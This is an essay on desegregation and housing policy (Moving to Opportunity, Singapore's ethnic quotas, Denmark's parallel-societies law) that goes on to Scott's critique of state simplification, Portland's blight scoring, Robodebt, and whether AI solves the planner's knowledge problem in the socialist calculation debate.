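The early results were disappointing. After four to seven years, Jeffrey Kling, Jeffrey Liebman and Lawrence Katz found no significant effect on adults' earnings or employment, although adults' mental health had improved. Compared with the control group, teenage girls were doing better, but teenage boys were taking more risks. After ten to fifteen years, adults in the restricted-voucher group had lower rates of extreme obesity and diabetes but still earned no more.

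Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Katz then used tax records to study the children, many of whom had been too young to work at the time of the earlier surveys. Those under 13 when their families joined earned about $1,600 a year more in their mid-twenties if their family had been offered a restricted voucher. That average includes the half who never used the voucher, so the effect of moving was larger, at roughly $3,500, or 31%. These younger children were also more likely to attend college. Children who were teenagers when their families joined gained nothing and may have lost slightly.

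The gains shrank fairly steadily with age at the time of the move, as expected if the benefit depends on how many years a child spends in the better area. This pattern makes it less likely that the researchers found the age cut-off only by searching for one. The earlier null results for adults still stand.

When Chicago demolished public housing in the 1990s, everyone in a condemned building had to leave and received a voucher. Studies of these moves therefore include families who would not have volunteered, whom a lottery among volunteers leaves out. Chyn found that displaced children earned 16% more as adults than children from nearby buildings that were not demolished. Chyn and Haggag found that they were also more likely to vote, by 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points in presidential elections. Compulsory clearance was therefore not always bad for the children it displaced. Unlike most families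 cleared under urban renewal, these households had a subsidy they could use to move to a safer and less poor neighbourhood.

### Singapore's ethnic quotas

Singapore began its Ethnic Integration Policy in 1989. The government's first allocation of public flats had mixed the population, but resales were producing new clusters, with Malays concentrating in Bedok and Tampines and Chinese in Hougang. The government remembered the deadly riots between Chinese and Malay residents in 1964 and did not want separate districts to form again.

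The quota limits each block to 87% Chinese, 25% Malay, and 15% Indian and other groups, and the limits for a whole neighbourhood are three points lower. When a group reaches its limit, its members can buy there only from sellers of the same group. The rule does not force anyone to move, but it is hard to avoid because close to four-fifths of residents live in public flats and private homes are far more expensive.

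Ceilings like these prevent extreme clustering but still allow a good deal of it. In a hypothetical town that is 15% Malay, with equal-sized blocks, all the Malay households could live in 60% of the blocks, each at the 25% ceiling. The dissimilarity index between blocks would then be 0.47. Under the neighbourhood ceiling of 22%, the index measured between neighbourhoods could be at most about 0.37.

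The quota's effects are hard to measure because it began across the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. It clearly keeps blocks from exceeding its ceiling, but there is little causal evidence of its effect on friendships, schooling or earnings.

The quotas burden some owners more than others. A Malay owner in a block that has reached its limit for Chinese households cannot sell to Chinese buyers, who make up about three-quarters of the population, and may have to wait or accept a lower price. The economist Maisy Wong found that the quotas distort resale prices in blocks that have reached their limits. Since 2022 the housing board has offered to buy back flats from some owners who cannot find an eligible buyer.

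Wong also used the quotas to estimate what residents want. People in every group wanted some neighbours from their own group, but once they had enough, they preferred the next one to come from another group. The policy may have lasted because it lets most people have both. A ceiling of 25%, for example, still leaves a Malay family with Malay neighbours.

### Denmark's parallel-societies law

Denmark passed a law to change who lived on particular estates by changing the buildings. In *Omdannelsesområderne på vej*, the social research centre VIVE calls the 2018 political agreement behind the law the most extensive measure in the history of Danish housing policy. The agreement's overall goal is for Denmark to have no "parallel societies" in 2030.

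Social- og Boligministeriet's *Redegørelse om parallelsamfund 2025* (2025), the housing ministry's annual report, sets out the definition. A social housing estate with at least 1,000 residents counts as disadvantaged if it meets two of four conditions:

- more than 40% of residents aged 18 to 64 are outside work and education
- the share of residents with criminal convictions is at least three times the national average
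- more than 60% of those aged 30 to 59 have only basic schooling
- average income is below 55% of the regional average

An estate becomes a parallel society if, in addition, more than half of its residents are immigrants or descendants of immigrants from "non-Western" countries. Australia and New Zealand count as Western, but Turkey does not. After five years as a parallel society, an estate becomes a transformation area. The municipality and the housing association must then reduce family social housing to at most 40% of the estate's homes by 1 January 2030.

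They can demolish flats, sell them, build other housing nearby or convert family flats into homes for students or the elderly. The choice can greatly affect how many tenants have to move. On an estate with 1,000 homes, 930 of them family social housing, selling or converting 530 flats would meet the target. Building 1,325 private homes would also meet it, without moving anyone. The association would have to pull down 884 of the 930 family homes if it relied on demolition alone.

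Municipalities used this freedom very differently. *Hvorfor så forskellige ghettoplaner?* (Nielsen, 2026) scores how drastic the plans for 15 areas were, counting demolition as the most drastic tool and conversion as the least. Finlandsparken in Vejle, which had an exemption from the full target and relied mainly on new building, scored 22%. Vollsmose in Odense, which planned to change more than the law required, scored 70%. The differences depended on whether the council already wanted to rebuild, whether it had enough planners, and whether it had just paid to renovate the flats it was now supposed to remove. In Kolding, where one renovation was nearly complete, a local interviewee called the law completely crazy. The mayor's party did not explain the differences.

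Progress in changing the housing mix has been slow. Social housing made up 93% of homes in the affected areas in 2010, and Nielsen cites an official forecast of 70% for the end of 2025. Three areas have told the ministry that they will miss the deadline.

The official lists have shrunk much faster. The Copenhagen Star's *Number of parallel societies in Denmark continues to decline* (2026) reports that Denmark had 29 parallel societies in 2018 and has four now. The housing minister, Jacob Mark, called this "a tremendous success". But an estate can leave the list without becoming more mixed, because it only has to stop meeting one of several conditions. Sundparken in Horsens left on 1 December 2026 because fewer residents were outside the labour market. Its physical transformation had not started when Nielsen wrote in September, and Politiken's *Boligområdet blev pillet af 'ghettolisten'* (2026)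 reports that residents must still move out. An estate that leaves may also move to a milder list. Seven of the 13 estates that the ministry added to its "prevention" list in 2024 had come from the stricter lists.

Residential figures do not show a matching fall in segregation. *Nyt danmarkskort* (Jäger, 2026) reports that people of Danish origin were a minority in ten parishes in January 2026, up from nine a year earlier. In Tingbjerg parish in Copenhagen, 65.6% of residents were immigrants or descendants from non-Western countries, although the Tingbjerg estate is no longer on the official list. These figures do not prove that the law failed, because parishes are not the same as estates and Denmark's immigrant population has grown, but they do show that the length of the list is a poor measure of mixing.

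Improvements on the estates have a similar weakness. In Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen, the share of residents outside the labour market fell from 39.6% to 25.9% in the year to early 2025, according to *Kvartalsvise indikatorer vedr. arbejdsmarkedstilknytning i omdannelsesområderne*. But Gammelgaard (2026) reports in *Ekspert advarer mod dansk parallelsamfundslov* that over a thousand residents have had to move because of the law and the rebuilding, so some of the improvement probably reflects a change in who lives there. Researchers would have to follow the people who left to know whether anyone's life improved.

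The ministry checked for one kind of displacement, which it calls "social export". After it tightened letting rules in the prevention areas, it found no sign that vulnerable people were moving to other municipalities in greater numbers. This is useful evidence, but it concerns letting rules rather than demolition, and the test would miss people who moved to another poor estate in the same municipality. Claus Bech-Danielsen, who leads the follow-up evaluation of the physical changes, warned in a talk that solving a problem in one place may simply move it to another, according to Kolding Kommune's *Det påvirker beboerne, hvordan man går til stålet*. The municipality adds that little is yet known about whether a new home or new neighbours improve the life chances of vulnerable residents.

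In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), the judges considered whether the Danish law discriminates. The case arose from lease terminations in Slagelse and Copenhagen, where the judges noted that tenants seemed to run a greater risk of losing their homes than people on equally poor estates with fewer immigrants. They held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, but that a rule covering several ethnic groups can still be inseparable from ethnic origin. They left national courts to decide whether the law discriminates directly and, if not, whether it discriminates indirectly without good enough justification.

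Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on a different dispute on 23 November 2026. A housing association in Helsingør had ended 91 leases on its Nøjsomhed estate to keep the estate from becoming a "hard ghetto", the older name for a transformation area. According to MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026), the rebuilding left the estate with fewer than 1,000 residents, so it no longer met the law's definition. The court ruled against the tenants in all seven cases. The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration* reports that the court held "non-Western" to be a neutral criterion and not a measure of ethnic origin. It also found no evidence that the terminations had disadvantaged particular ethnic groups. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, objected that the judges had looked at the law's wording more than at how it works in practice.

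### Comparing the four

The evidence for a reduction in measured segregation is strongest for busing, which was compulsory. Singapore's quota is also compulsory and firmly limits clustering, but how much it lowered segregation is harder to say. The voucher programmes were voluntary and helped many of the children who moved early, but they were far too small to change segregation across a city. Denmark used compulsion against tenants, and so far it has shorter lists of targeted neighbourhoods and fewer social flats, but neither result shows that the population is more evenly spread.

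Compulsory programmes seem to have worked best where the rules covered nearly everyone and were hard to avoid. A county-wide school district and a national housing board met both conditions, but Detroit, surrounded by separate suburban districts, did not. Denmark's law applies only to estates above certain thresholds, so a family that has to leave one can end up on a similar estate that falls just below those thresholds.

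The benefits to individuals followed a different pattern. They were largest for children who spent many years in a better school or neighbourhood, and small or absent for adults who moved. A planner trying to improve lives would therefore have a reason to favour a family with a four-year-old over one with a sixteen-year-old, which a planner aiming only to lower a segregation index would not have. The first results from Moving to Opportunity could not have shown the greater benefit to younger children, because those children had not yet grown up.

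## How planners simplify a society in order to act on it

All these programmes sorted people or buildings into categories. Singapore's housing board counts Chinese, Malay and Indian households, Danish officials count residents from "non-Western" countries, and American clearance agencies counted substandard dwellings. Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that central authorities can't govern without such categories, and that acting on them has contributed to some of the twentieth century's worst planning disasters.

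### Scott's argument

An official who wants to tax, conscript or house people has to compare strangers in places the official has never visited, and local descriptions are little help. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott contrasts local names, which suit people who already know the area, with official names, which have to guide an outsider. For example, people in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells residents where the road goes, but the state needs one name for the whole road and calls it Route 77.

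The official categories keep what the authority needs and drop most of the rest, including local knowledge, or mētis. In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Scott's description of mētis as coming from "long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks". A farmer knows which corner of a field floods, and a tenant knows which shopkeeper will wait until payday. Such knowledge is hard to record on a form because it varies from place to place. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument about the scattered knowledge that market prices bring together.

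Scott uses scientific forestry as his model of what happens next. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from state forests, so they recorded each forest as a volume of saleable wood. Their tables left out the grazing, resin, medicinal plants and game that villagers took from the same land. Foresters then made the forests match the tables by replacing mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce of the same age, which were easy to count and cut.

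The first crop of spruce did very well. Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so yields fell only with later crops, by as much as 20 to 30%. The first trees had lived off soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had removed many of the plants and animals that renewed it. Later foresters put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace what was missing.

Governments have also changed people to fit their records. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines had officials hand out surnames from a printed catalogue, because many families had no fixed surname and tax collectors could not tell people apart. People came to need the new name to deal with the courts or the tax office, so it became part of how they lived.

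Scott doesn't think simplification is harmful in itself, and vaccination programmes depend on it as much as conscription does. He argues that the great disasters combined four conditions:

- officials had simplified nature and society into categories they could act on
- they believed in high modernism, the idea that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines
- the state was willing and able to force the design on people
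- the public was too weak to resist

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* covers cases including Soviet collectivization and Tanzania's planned villages, into which the government moved about five million people in the 1970s. Reviewers have objected that Scott chose failures, so his cases can't show how often simplification goes wrong.

American urban renewal only partly meets the conditions. The agencies could force owners to sell, but elections, councils and courts constrained them. If resistance matters as much as Scott thinks, clearance should have been most common where residents had the least power. That fits LaVoice's finding that cities cleared Black districts more often than otherwise similar ones. It also fits what happened in New York's West Village, which planners tried to designate as blighted in 1961. The writer Jane Jacobs, who lived there, organized her neighbours, and the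 city dropped the plan the next year.

But people whom the state can't see are not always free. In a reply to Scott, also published in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong describes Anoup, a tenant of the landowner Flavius Apion under the Roman emperor Justinian. Apion's private soldiers beat tenants who displeased him, and Justinian disapproved but had little power in the countryside. Better records might not have saved Anoup, since Apion also ran the emperor's bureaucracy. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume that illegibility protects people. Illegibility also hurt the families displaced by American clearance, because gaps in cities' records made the damage harder to prove.

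### How Portland scored blight

The City Planning Commission in Portland, Oregon, recorded in unusual detail how it measured blight. For *A Portland Residential Blight Analysis*, which the City of Portland dates to 1961, staff gave each of the city's 61 census tracts up to 120 penalty points.

| Measure | Maximum penalty | What added points |
|---|---|---|
| Dilapidation | 20 | More dwellings classed as dilapidated |
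| Land use | 20 | Shops and industry mixed with homes |
| House values | 17.5 | More houses worth under $5,000 |
| Age | 15 | More dwellings built before 1920 |
| Rent | 12.5 | More rents under $40 a month |
| Family income | 12.5 | More families on under $3,000 a year |
| Crime | 10 | More offences per resident |
| Crowding | 7.5 | More dwellings with over one person per room |
| Parks | 5 | Less parkland per resident |

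The planners counted a rent of $35 against a district, although it may have been what the tenant liked most about living there. Low rents, low house values and low incomes could together add 42.5 points to a tract's blight score, more than twice the maximum for dilapidation. Age and mixed land use could add another 35. A tract with the maximum on these five measures and no points for dilapidation, crime, crowding or lack of parks would have scored 77.5, just short of the worst third, which the planners called "generally blighted".

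The staff knew they might choose measures that confirmed what they already believed. To avoid this, they began with 48 measures, many from other cities, and judged 22 useful. They then kept only the 12 for which they could get data easily, and dropped three of those. They dropped the tuberculosis rate, for example, because the disease was concentrated in one small area and so the rate did little to rank the rest of the city. Most of the remaining figures came from the 1950 census, when rent controls were still in force. The staff said they had no time to correct for that.

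Much of the score was relative. For each measure, the staff divided the tracts into six groups of about ten, so some tracts would get the maximum penalty no matter how good Portland's housing was. Three downtown tracts had no single-family houses to value, so the staff assumed they would do as badly on house values as they had on everything else. One of them lost 17 of the 17.5 points as a result.

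None of the nine measures covered how long people had lived in a district, whether they had relatives nearby, who gave them credit or which shops depended on them as customers. The staff meant the score as a quick first look and added a map of individual blocks because one bad patch could raise a whole tract's score.

The city's next attempt was more detailed but still ignored these relationships. The Portland City Planning Commission's *Techniques for Measuring Blight* (1965) describes how planners used tax assessors' records to rate individual buildings, partly to learn which areas they could repair and which they would have to clear. They rated houses by depreciation and by the cost of rebuilding them. For commercial property they also considered "economic blight", so a shop could get a worse rating because local people had less money to spend.

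The band of very high scores east of the river included part of Albina, the centre of Black Portland. In 1962 a study by the city's development commission described central Albina as "beyond rehabilitation" and called clearance the only apparent solution, according to The Skanner. The City of Portland reports that Albina's Eliot neighbourhood lost 3,000 people, half its population, to forced displacement in the 1960s. A hospital cleared more than 200 properties for a new campus. In 1971 the hospital and several public agencies promised 180 to 300 replacement homes, which nobody built. The blight score can't have caused all of this, because voters and federal officials had approved an arena and a highway in the area several years before the staff compiled the score.

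### What Jacobs saw in the North End

A Boston planner once told Jane Jacobs that the North End was the city's worst slum because it had 275 dwellings per net acre. When she asked for other figures, he conceded that the district had Boston's lowest rates of delinquency, disease and infant mortality, and its lowest rents relative to income. He already had evidence that he was wrong to classify the district as a slum, but he continued to do so. *Dark Age Ahead or Systems of Survival?* reprints the conversation from her 1961 book *The Death and Life of Great American Cities*.

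Jacobs thought the North End did well partly because of features that planners counted as faults. When shops and workshops stand among homes, people are on the street for most of the day, and they keep an eye on children and strangers. Old buildings are cheap, and Lang explains in *Imagine Boston 2030 book review* that Jacobs valued them because people of modest means could repair a home or start a business in one. Portland's planners penalized both mixed uses and old buildings, but they avoided the Boston planner's mistake of treating density as crowding because they counted people per room instead of dwellings per acre.

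Jacobs also reported that banks had lent almost nothing in the North End since the Depression, so residents had paid for repairs with the earnings of local businesses and traded skilled work with relatives and neighbours. A planner who surveyed mortgages would have found no investment, and one who surveyed the buildings would have seen the improvements but not the relationships that made them possible. Clearance would have destroyed those relationships along with the buildings.

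Boston did clear the West End, a neighbouring district that Jacobs called "lively, stable, low-rent" (quoted by Lang). The psychologist Marc Fried interviewed former residents about two years after they had moved. He judged that 46% of the women and 38% of the men had suffered severe or lasting grief, and that it was worse among those most attached to the district. In Southwest Washington, most of the families that Thursz traced preferred their new homes. But many of the old homes had been in very poor condition, and nothing in Jacobs's account suggests that such housing was good for anyone.

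The sociologist Herbert Gans, who had lived in the West End before its clearance, agreed that it was not a slum. But he thought Jacobs gave too much credit to streets and buildings and too little to the culture of the working-class families who used them. If Gans was right, a planner who copied the North End's street plan elsewhere would not get its low delinquency rate. Jacobs also wrote mostly about places that were doing well, and other old, dense and mixed districts may have done badly. Gans and Jacobs disagreed about which missing information mattered most, and a blight score would not have helped settle the question.

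### Two districts with the same record

In May 2026, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that official statistics, market prices and AI models are different kinds of coarse-graining, meaning that each compresses something complex and discards information.

In Portland, for example, tracts 12 and 41 scored 62 and 61.5 for different reasons, but anyone who saw only the totals would treat them alike. In tract 12, about half the homes dated from before 1920, many stood among shops and industry, and few houses were cheap. Tract 41 had newer homes and little mixed use, but it got the maximum penalty for low house values, low rents and crowding.

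The planners could have told these tracts apart by looking at the nine separate scores. But two tracts with the same nine scores could still differ in everything that the staff had not recorded. Let s stand for everything that is true of a district, and φ(s) for the planner's record of it. The planner chooses an act using only the record, by some rule π. If two districts have the same record, they must get the same treatment:

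if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then π(φ(s₁)) = π(φ(s₂))

The cost depends on how differently the districts respond. In this hypothetical case, the numbers stand for the total benefit to residents:

| | Clear | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| District 1, where residents have few local ties | +10 | +2 |
| District 2, where residents depend on one another | −20 | +5 |

The best plan would clear District 1 and repair District 2, for a total of 15. A planner with identical records for both can clear both, for −10, or repair both, for +7. Tossing a coin for each district would do worse, on average, than repairing both. A more powerful optimizer might find the +7 faster, but it could not get the other 8 points, because its data are the same for both districts. Someone would have to collect a fact that distinguishes the districts or leave the choice to people who already know which is which.

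Losing detail does no harm if the same act is best in both districts. A planner therefore needs only a description of the society that keeps the differences that change which act is best. But it is hard to know in advance which differences those are. For example, a planner who has never thought about credit between neighbours has no reason to survey it.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, widely known as Robodebt, used software that mistakenly treated a person's average income as their actual income in each fortnight. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The software divided that total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the system calculated a debt.

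Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and draws benefit for the other half. The software averages the earnings over the whole year, so it treats the person as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, when the true figure was zero. A single jobseeker at the time received about A$530 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 would have reduced that to almost nothing. The software would therefore calculate a debt of roughly A$6,800 for someone who owed nothing. Averaging also understates earnings in the 13 working fortnights, but that doesn't cancel the debt, because the person drew no benefit in those fortnights.

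Someone else who earned A$1,000 every fortnight while drawing benefit, and reported none of it, really would have been overpaid. Both people have the same annual total, so a calculation based on that total alone cannot distinguish the honest claimant from the one who was overpaid.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was unlawful, and that the proposal ministers approved the next year left the warning out. The commission also criticized the government for making claimants disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several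 years old. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's eventual cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions. About 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

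Robodebt used no machine learning, and its arithmetic was correct. A far more capable system would have made the same mistake if it had used only annual totals and had to produce a debt figure for everyone. Better data has largely fixed the problem, because Australian employers now report earnings each time they pay their staff and the welfare agency can use those reports. But a lack of data was only part of what went wrong, because the officials responsible used annual totals despite having good reason to know that these could not establish fortnightly income.

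### Whether machine learning escapes the problem

A modern AI system could use thousands of features where Portland's planners used nine. Even critics such as Farrell and Fourcade accept, in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), that machine learning discards much less information than older bureaucracies did. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups, and a viewer's choices can change the groups. The categories can also capture some tacit knowledge that written rules miss.

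But more features don't always improve predictions much. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how American children were doing at age 15. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, collected since the children were born. Their best models explained less than a quarter of the variation in any outcome, and did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Some important influences were missing from the data, and others had arisen after the last survey the teams could use.

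The result may be partly out of date, because four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning and current models are far more capable than those in the contest. But no model can recover a fact that nobody recorded and that left no trace in the rest of the data. Extra features help when they make φ(s) different for districts that need different treatment, and they may not do that.

Language models offer a way around this because they can question people and interpret their answers. A system that asked Robodebt claimants when they had worked could have resolved many cases in minutes. In a district marked for clearance, residents could tell it in their own words who looks after their children or lends them money. Farrell and Shalizi, who are sceptical of AI as a replacement for bureaucracy, concede that language models can go a long way towards combining scattered information,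 such as paperwork in a Nebraska field office and statistics from Florida. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell leaves open whether such models can capture the local knowledge that Scott valued, and points out that they are neither written rules nor practical experience.

Farrell and Shalizi's main objection is that statistical models handle unusual cases badly. Developers train these models to do well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better ones in common situations. Results are worst for small groups and new problems, and the model may give no sign that its output is unreliable. Farrell and Shalizi quote Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who compare algorithms with the officials who deal directly with the public. An official who meets a strange case can use it to rethink what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned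 in training. Farrell and Shalizi also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that AI summaries of public comments are good at finding common themes but bad at finding the one comment from which officials would learn something new.

This argument is strong against a model that sorts people by a fixed score, but weaker against a system that can question them. A better model can also improve on both rare and common cases, so the trade-off is not a permanent limit. Berliner's point is harder to answer, because a fair summary of opinion could easily leave out the most useful comment. For example, 9,000 residents might complain about parking while one explains that the only pharmacy serving the estate will close. A system could search for surprising comments as well as common ones, but judging which surprises matter takes some of the local knowledge it lacks.

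Asking people also doesn't help if their answers can't change the decision. Robodebt's claimants telephoned, wrote letters and complained to the press for years, but officials kept averaging their incomes. A language model that recorded their explanations perfectly would not have helped while the rule still treated the annual average as evidence of a debt.

Farrell and Fourcade add that people can fight a classification only if they know about it, a problem that gets worse as the categories get finer. When American lenders refused loans in Black neighbourhoods, anyone with the map could see the boundary and object to it. Credit scores are much harder to contest, and some lenders have used signals as obscure as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Portland's nine measures were crude, but a resident who saw the list could have asked why cheap rent was a fault. Nobody can ask that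 about thousands of features whose meaning even the developers may not understand.

This bears on the last of Scott's four conditions, a public too weak to resist. A planner with machine learning may make fewer crude mistakes than Portland's did, but the people harmed by the remaining mistakes could find it harder to say what had gone wrong. Farrell and Shalizi compare these people to nineteenth-century farmers who sold grain in Chicago. Grain elevator owners profited by mixing wheat of different qualities until it just qualified for a higher grade. The farmers suspected they were being robbed but struggled to organize against a grading system that looked technical and was hard to explain.

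## Whether more computing power solves the planner's knowledge problem

Portland's planners left out facts they could have collected if they had thought to ask. Since 1920, economists have argued about the harder case of whether a planner running an entire economy could ever have the facts it needs. This dispute, the socialist calculation debate, revived in 2026 because AI can process far more information than any planning ministry could.

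A planner might be unable to compute the best plan, even with all the facts. It might be unable to collect the facts, because they are scattered or because people hide them. Or the facts might not exist until people choose, trade and try things out. AI affects these three obstacles very differently, though both sides of the debate often treat them as one problem.

### From Mises to Hayek

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a state that owned every mine, factory and machine would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would make transport cheaper, but it would use steel, coal and labour that other projects also need. In a market economy these things have prices, so a builder can compare the cost with the saving. If the state owns them all, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Mises accepted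 that people could still trade consumer goods, and that the state might know exactly which goods they wanted most. But he thought the state could not find the cheapest way to make them.

In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planner could find the prices by trial and error. They borrowed the idea from Léon Walras, who had imagined an auctioneer calling out prices until supply matched demand, as the finance professor Craig Pirrong explains in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. In Lange's version, the planner sets a price for coal and tells mine managers to expand output until another tonne would cost more than that price. If coal runs short, the planner raises the price. In this hypothetical case, it adds $1 for every 40 tonnes of shortage:

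| Round | Price per tonne | Tonnes wanted | Tonnes offered | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | $5.00 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | $6.00 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | $6.50 | 75 | 65 | 10 |

The price of coal approaches $7, at which the shortage disappears, even though the planner never learns any mine's costs or why anyone wants coal. Lange was so confident that he proposed a statue of Mises in the hall of the future Central Planning Board, in thanks for raising the problem.

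In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a planner with all the relevant facts would face a problem "purely one of logic", but denied that any planner could have them all. Much useful knowledge concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. This overlaps with Scott's local knowledge but also includes passing facts that can be learned without long practice. Statistics lose such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Many would also be out of date by the time a planning board had gathered them.

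Hayek thought prices let people act on knowledge scattered across the economy without anyone gathering it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of buyers use less of it. They would do the same if someone had found a new use for tin, and they don't need to know which happened. Lange's planner could also raise the price of tin, but only after noticing the shortage. The planner would also have to trust each manager's account of what production costs, and Hayek pointed out that costs vary greatly between managers using the same equipment.

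Computers gave Lange's side new hope. In the 1960s Lange wrote that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than half a second, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at the cost. Chile's socialist government began a smaller project using telex machines in 1971, and the 1973 coup ended it.

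Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's argument. In 2026 the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu went further, writing that AI offers the promise of "transcending price information altogether" by predicting what people want and what producers can make (quoted in Pirrong). Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм*, a Russian account of an article in The Economist, reports that Chinese economists, some with links to state planning, see AI as a cure for the failures of Soviet planning. But Farquharson's *Zhou Tianyong* (2026) introduces a former Central Party School official who argues that high technology is no substitute for economic reform.

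### Computing the best plan

Computers already solve large planning problems when someone supplies the facts. In much of the United States, a grid operator collects offers from power companies to generate electricity and bids from buyers to purchase it. Both can vary by location and by hour or five-minute interval. An algorithm then selects which plants will run. Pirrong, who thinks AI planning is foolish, acknowledges that this closely resembles what Lange and Lerner proposed.

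Planning a whole economy means solving a very large set of equations. With the textbook method, the work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten times as many goods. The number of goods is also larger than it looks, because the same product counts as a different good in each place and on each day. Bread in one town today is no use to someone in another town next week. A million products in a thousand towns over 365 days make 365 billion separate goods.

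Most goods depend directly on only a few others, which greatly reduces the computation needed to plan an economy. Naidu, in *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, suggests that the economy may also have a simpler underlying structure that a planner could approximate, though only continual testing would show whether it does. A planner doesn't need a perfect plan either, since markets don't produce one. Computing a good plan from known facts is unlikely to be the obstacle for a very capable AI system.

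This undermines the strictest form of Mises's claim. Suppose one more tonne of steel would let the planner make goods worth an extra $500 to consumers. Steel is then worth $500 a tonne within the plan, although nobody has sold any. Economists call this value a shadow price, and a planner could use it to decide about the railway. Hayek himself wrote that a single mind with all the data would have to work with values of this kind.

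The economist Lynne Kiesling objects in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* that this is computation, not economic calculation, because the cost of using steel for a railway depends on what else people would have wanted the steel for. She is right that the $500 figure has to be based on something. But the difficulty is then learning what people want, which faster computers alone can't do.

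Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the most careful argument that AI favours central control. Their model compares two ways of running a business with N similar branches. Either each local manager owns a branch, or a headquarters owns them all but has the capacity to coordinate only K of them. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

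Here λ is how many times as productive an extra bit of effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the branches, and α is the share of that effort's ordinary value that a manager could still get without headquarters. With 100 branches and α at 0.2, λ must be at least 2.4 if headquarters can handle only 50 branches, but 1.2 is enough if AI lets it handle all 100.

But AI also gives the planner more to coordinate. Companies with AI can design more products, change prices more often and write more complicated contracts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognize that machines may increase the number of situations a plan has to cover, though they still expect more centralization overall. In their formula, if the number of branches doubles from 100 to 200 and the headquarters' capacity doubles from 50 to 100, the threshold stays at about 2.4. A planner could therefore become far more capable than any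 in history and still fall behind the economy it is trying to plan.

### Collecting the facts

A Vesti.ru article uses canned seaweed to illustrate the failure of Soviet planning. The plan for 1981–1985 called for mass production because seaweed was cheap, but hardly anyone wanted it, and the cans piled up in pyramids. The article blames calculators and primitive computers, but a faster computer would have produced the same plan if it had no data on how few people liked seaweed. A planner with daily sales figures from every shop, and willing to act on them, could have cut production within weeks.

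Modern planners can get data like that, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can also capture knowledge that people have never written down. Systems learn, for example, from recordings of skilled workers and from sensors in fleets of vehicles. In their model, local ownership always does better when a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, but once it can, the gains from coordination can make ownership by headquarters better.

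Cosmos Institute doubts that the most important knowledge can be passed to a planner. A bank manager meeting a borrower may sense that something is wrong without being able to say what she noticed. A model trained on the bank's loan records would miss whatever nobody wrote down, such as the handshake, but a system that took part in the meetings might learn to notice the same things. Self-driving cars have already learned a skill that human drivers can't fully explain. Cosmos Institute replies that reading people is a different kind of task from driving, but that is a prediction about what AI won't learn to do, and such predictions have often been wrong.

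People also have reasons to mislead a planner. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 tonnes a year, and its manager earns a bonus for exceeding a target based on the capacity the manager reports. The manager will do better by reporting 800. The manager may also ask for 120 tonnes of steel when 100 would do, in case the next delivery is late. If every factory does this, even a perfectly computed plan will be based on false figures. Naidu lists hoarding among the problems of actual socialist economies, along with "soft budgets", where managers can overspend because they expect the state to rescue them.

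Even some advocates of planning accept that better technology is not enough to solve the knowledge problem. P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes two of them, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who write that the problem of information has "a social as well as a technical aspect". Private companies have the same problem. Pirrong points out that employees know a lot that their employers don't, and that firms use accounting systems and pay schemes partly to find it out.

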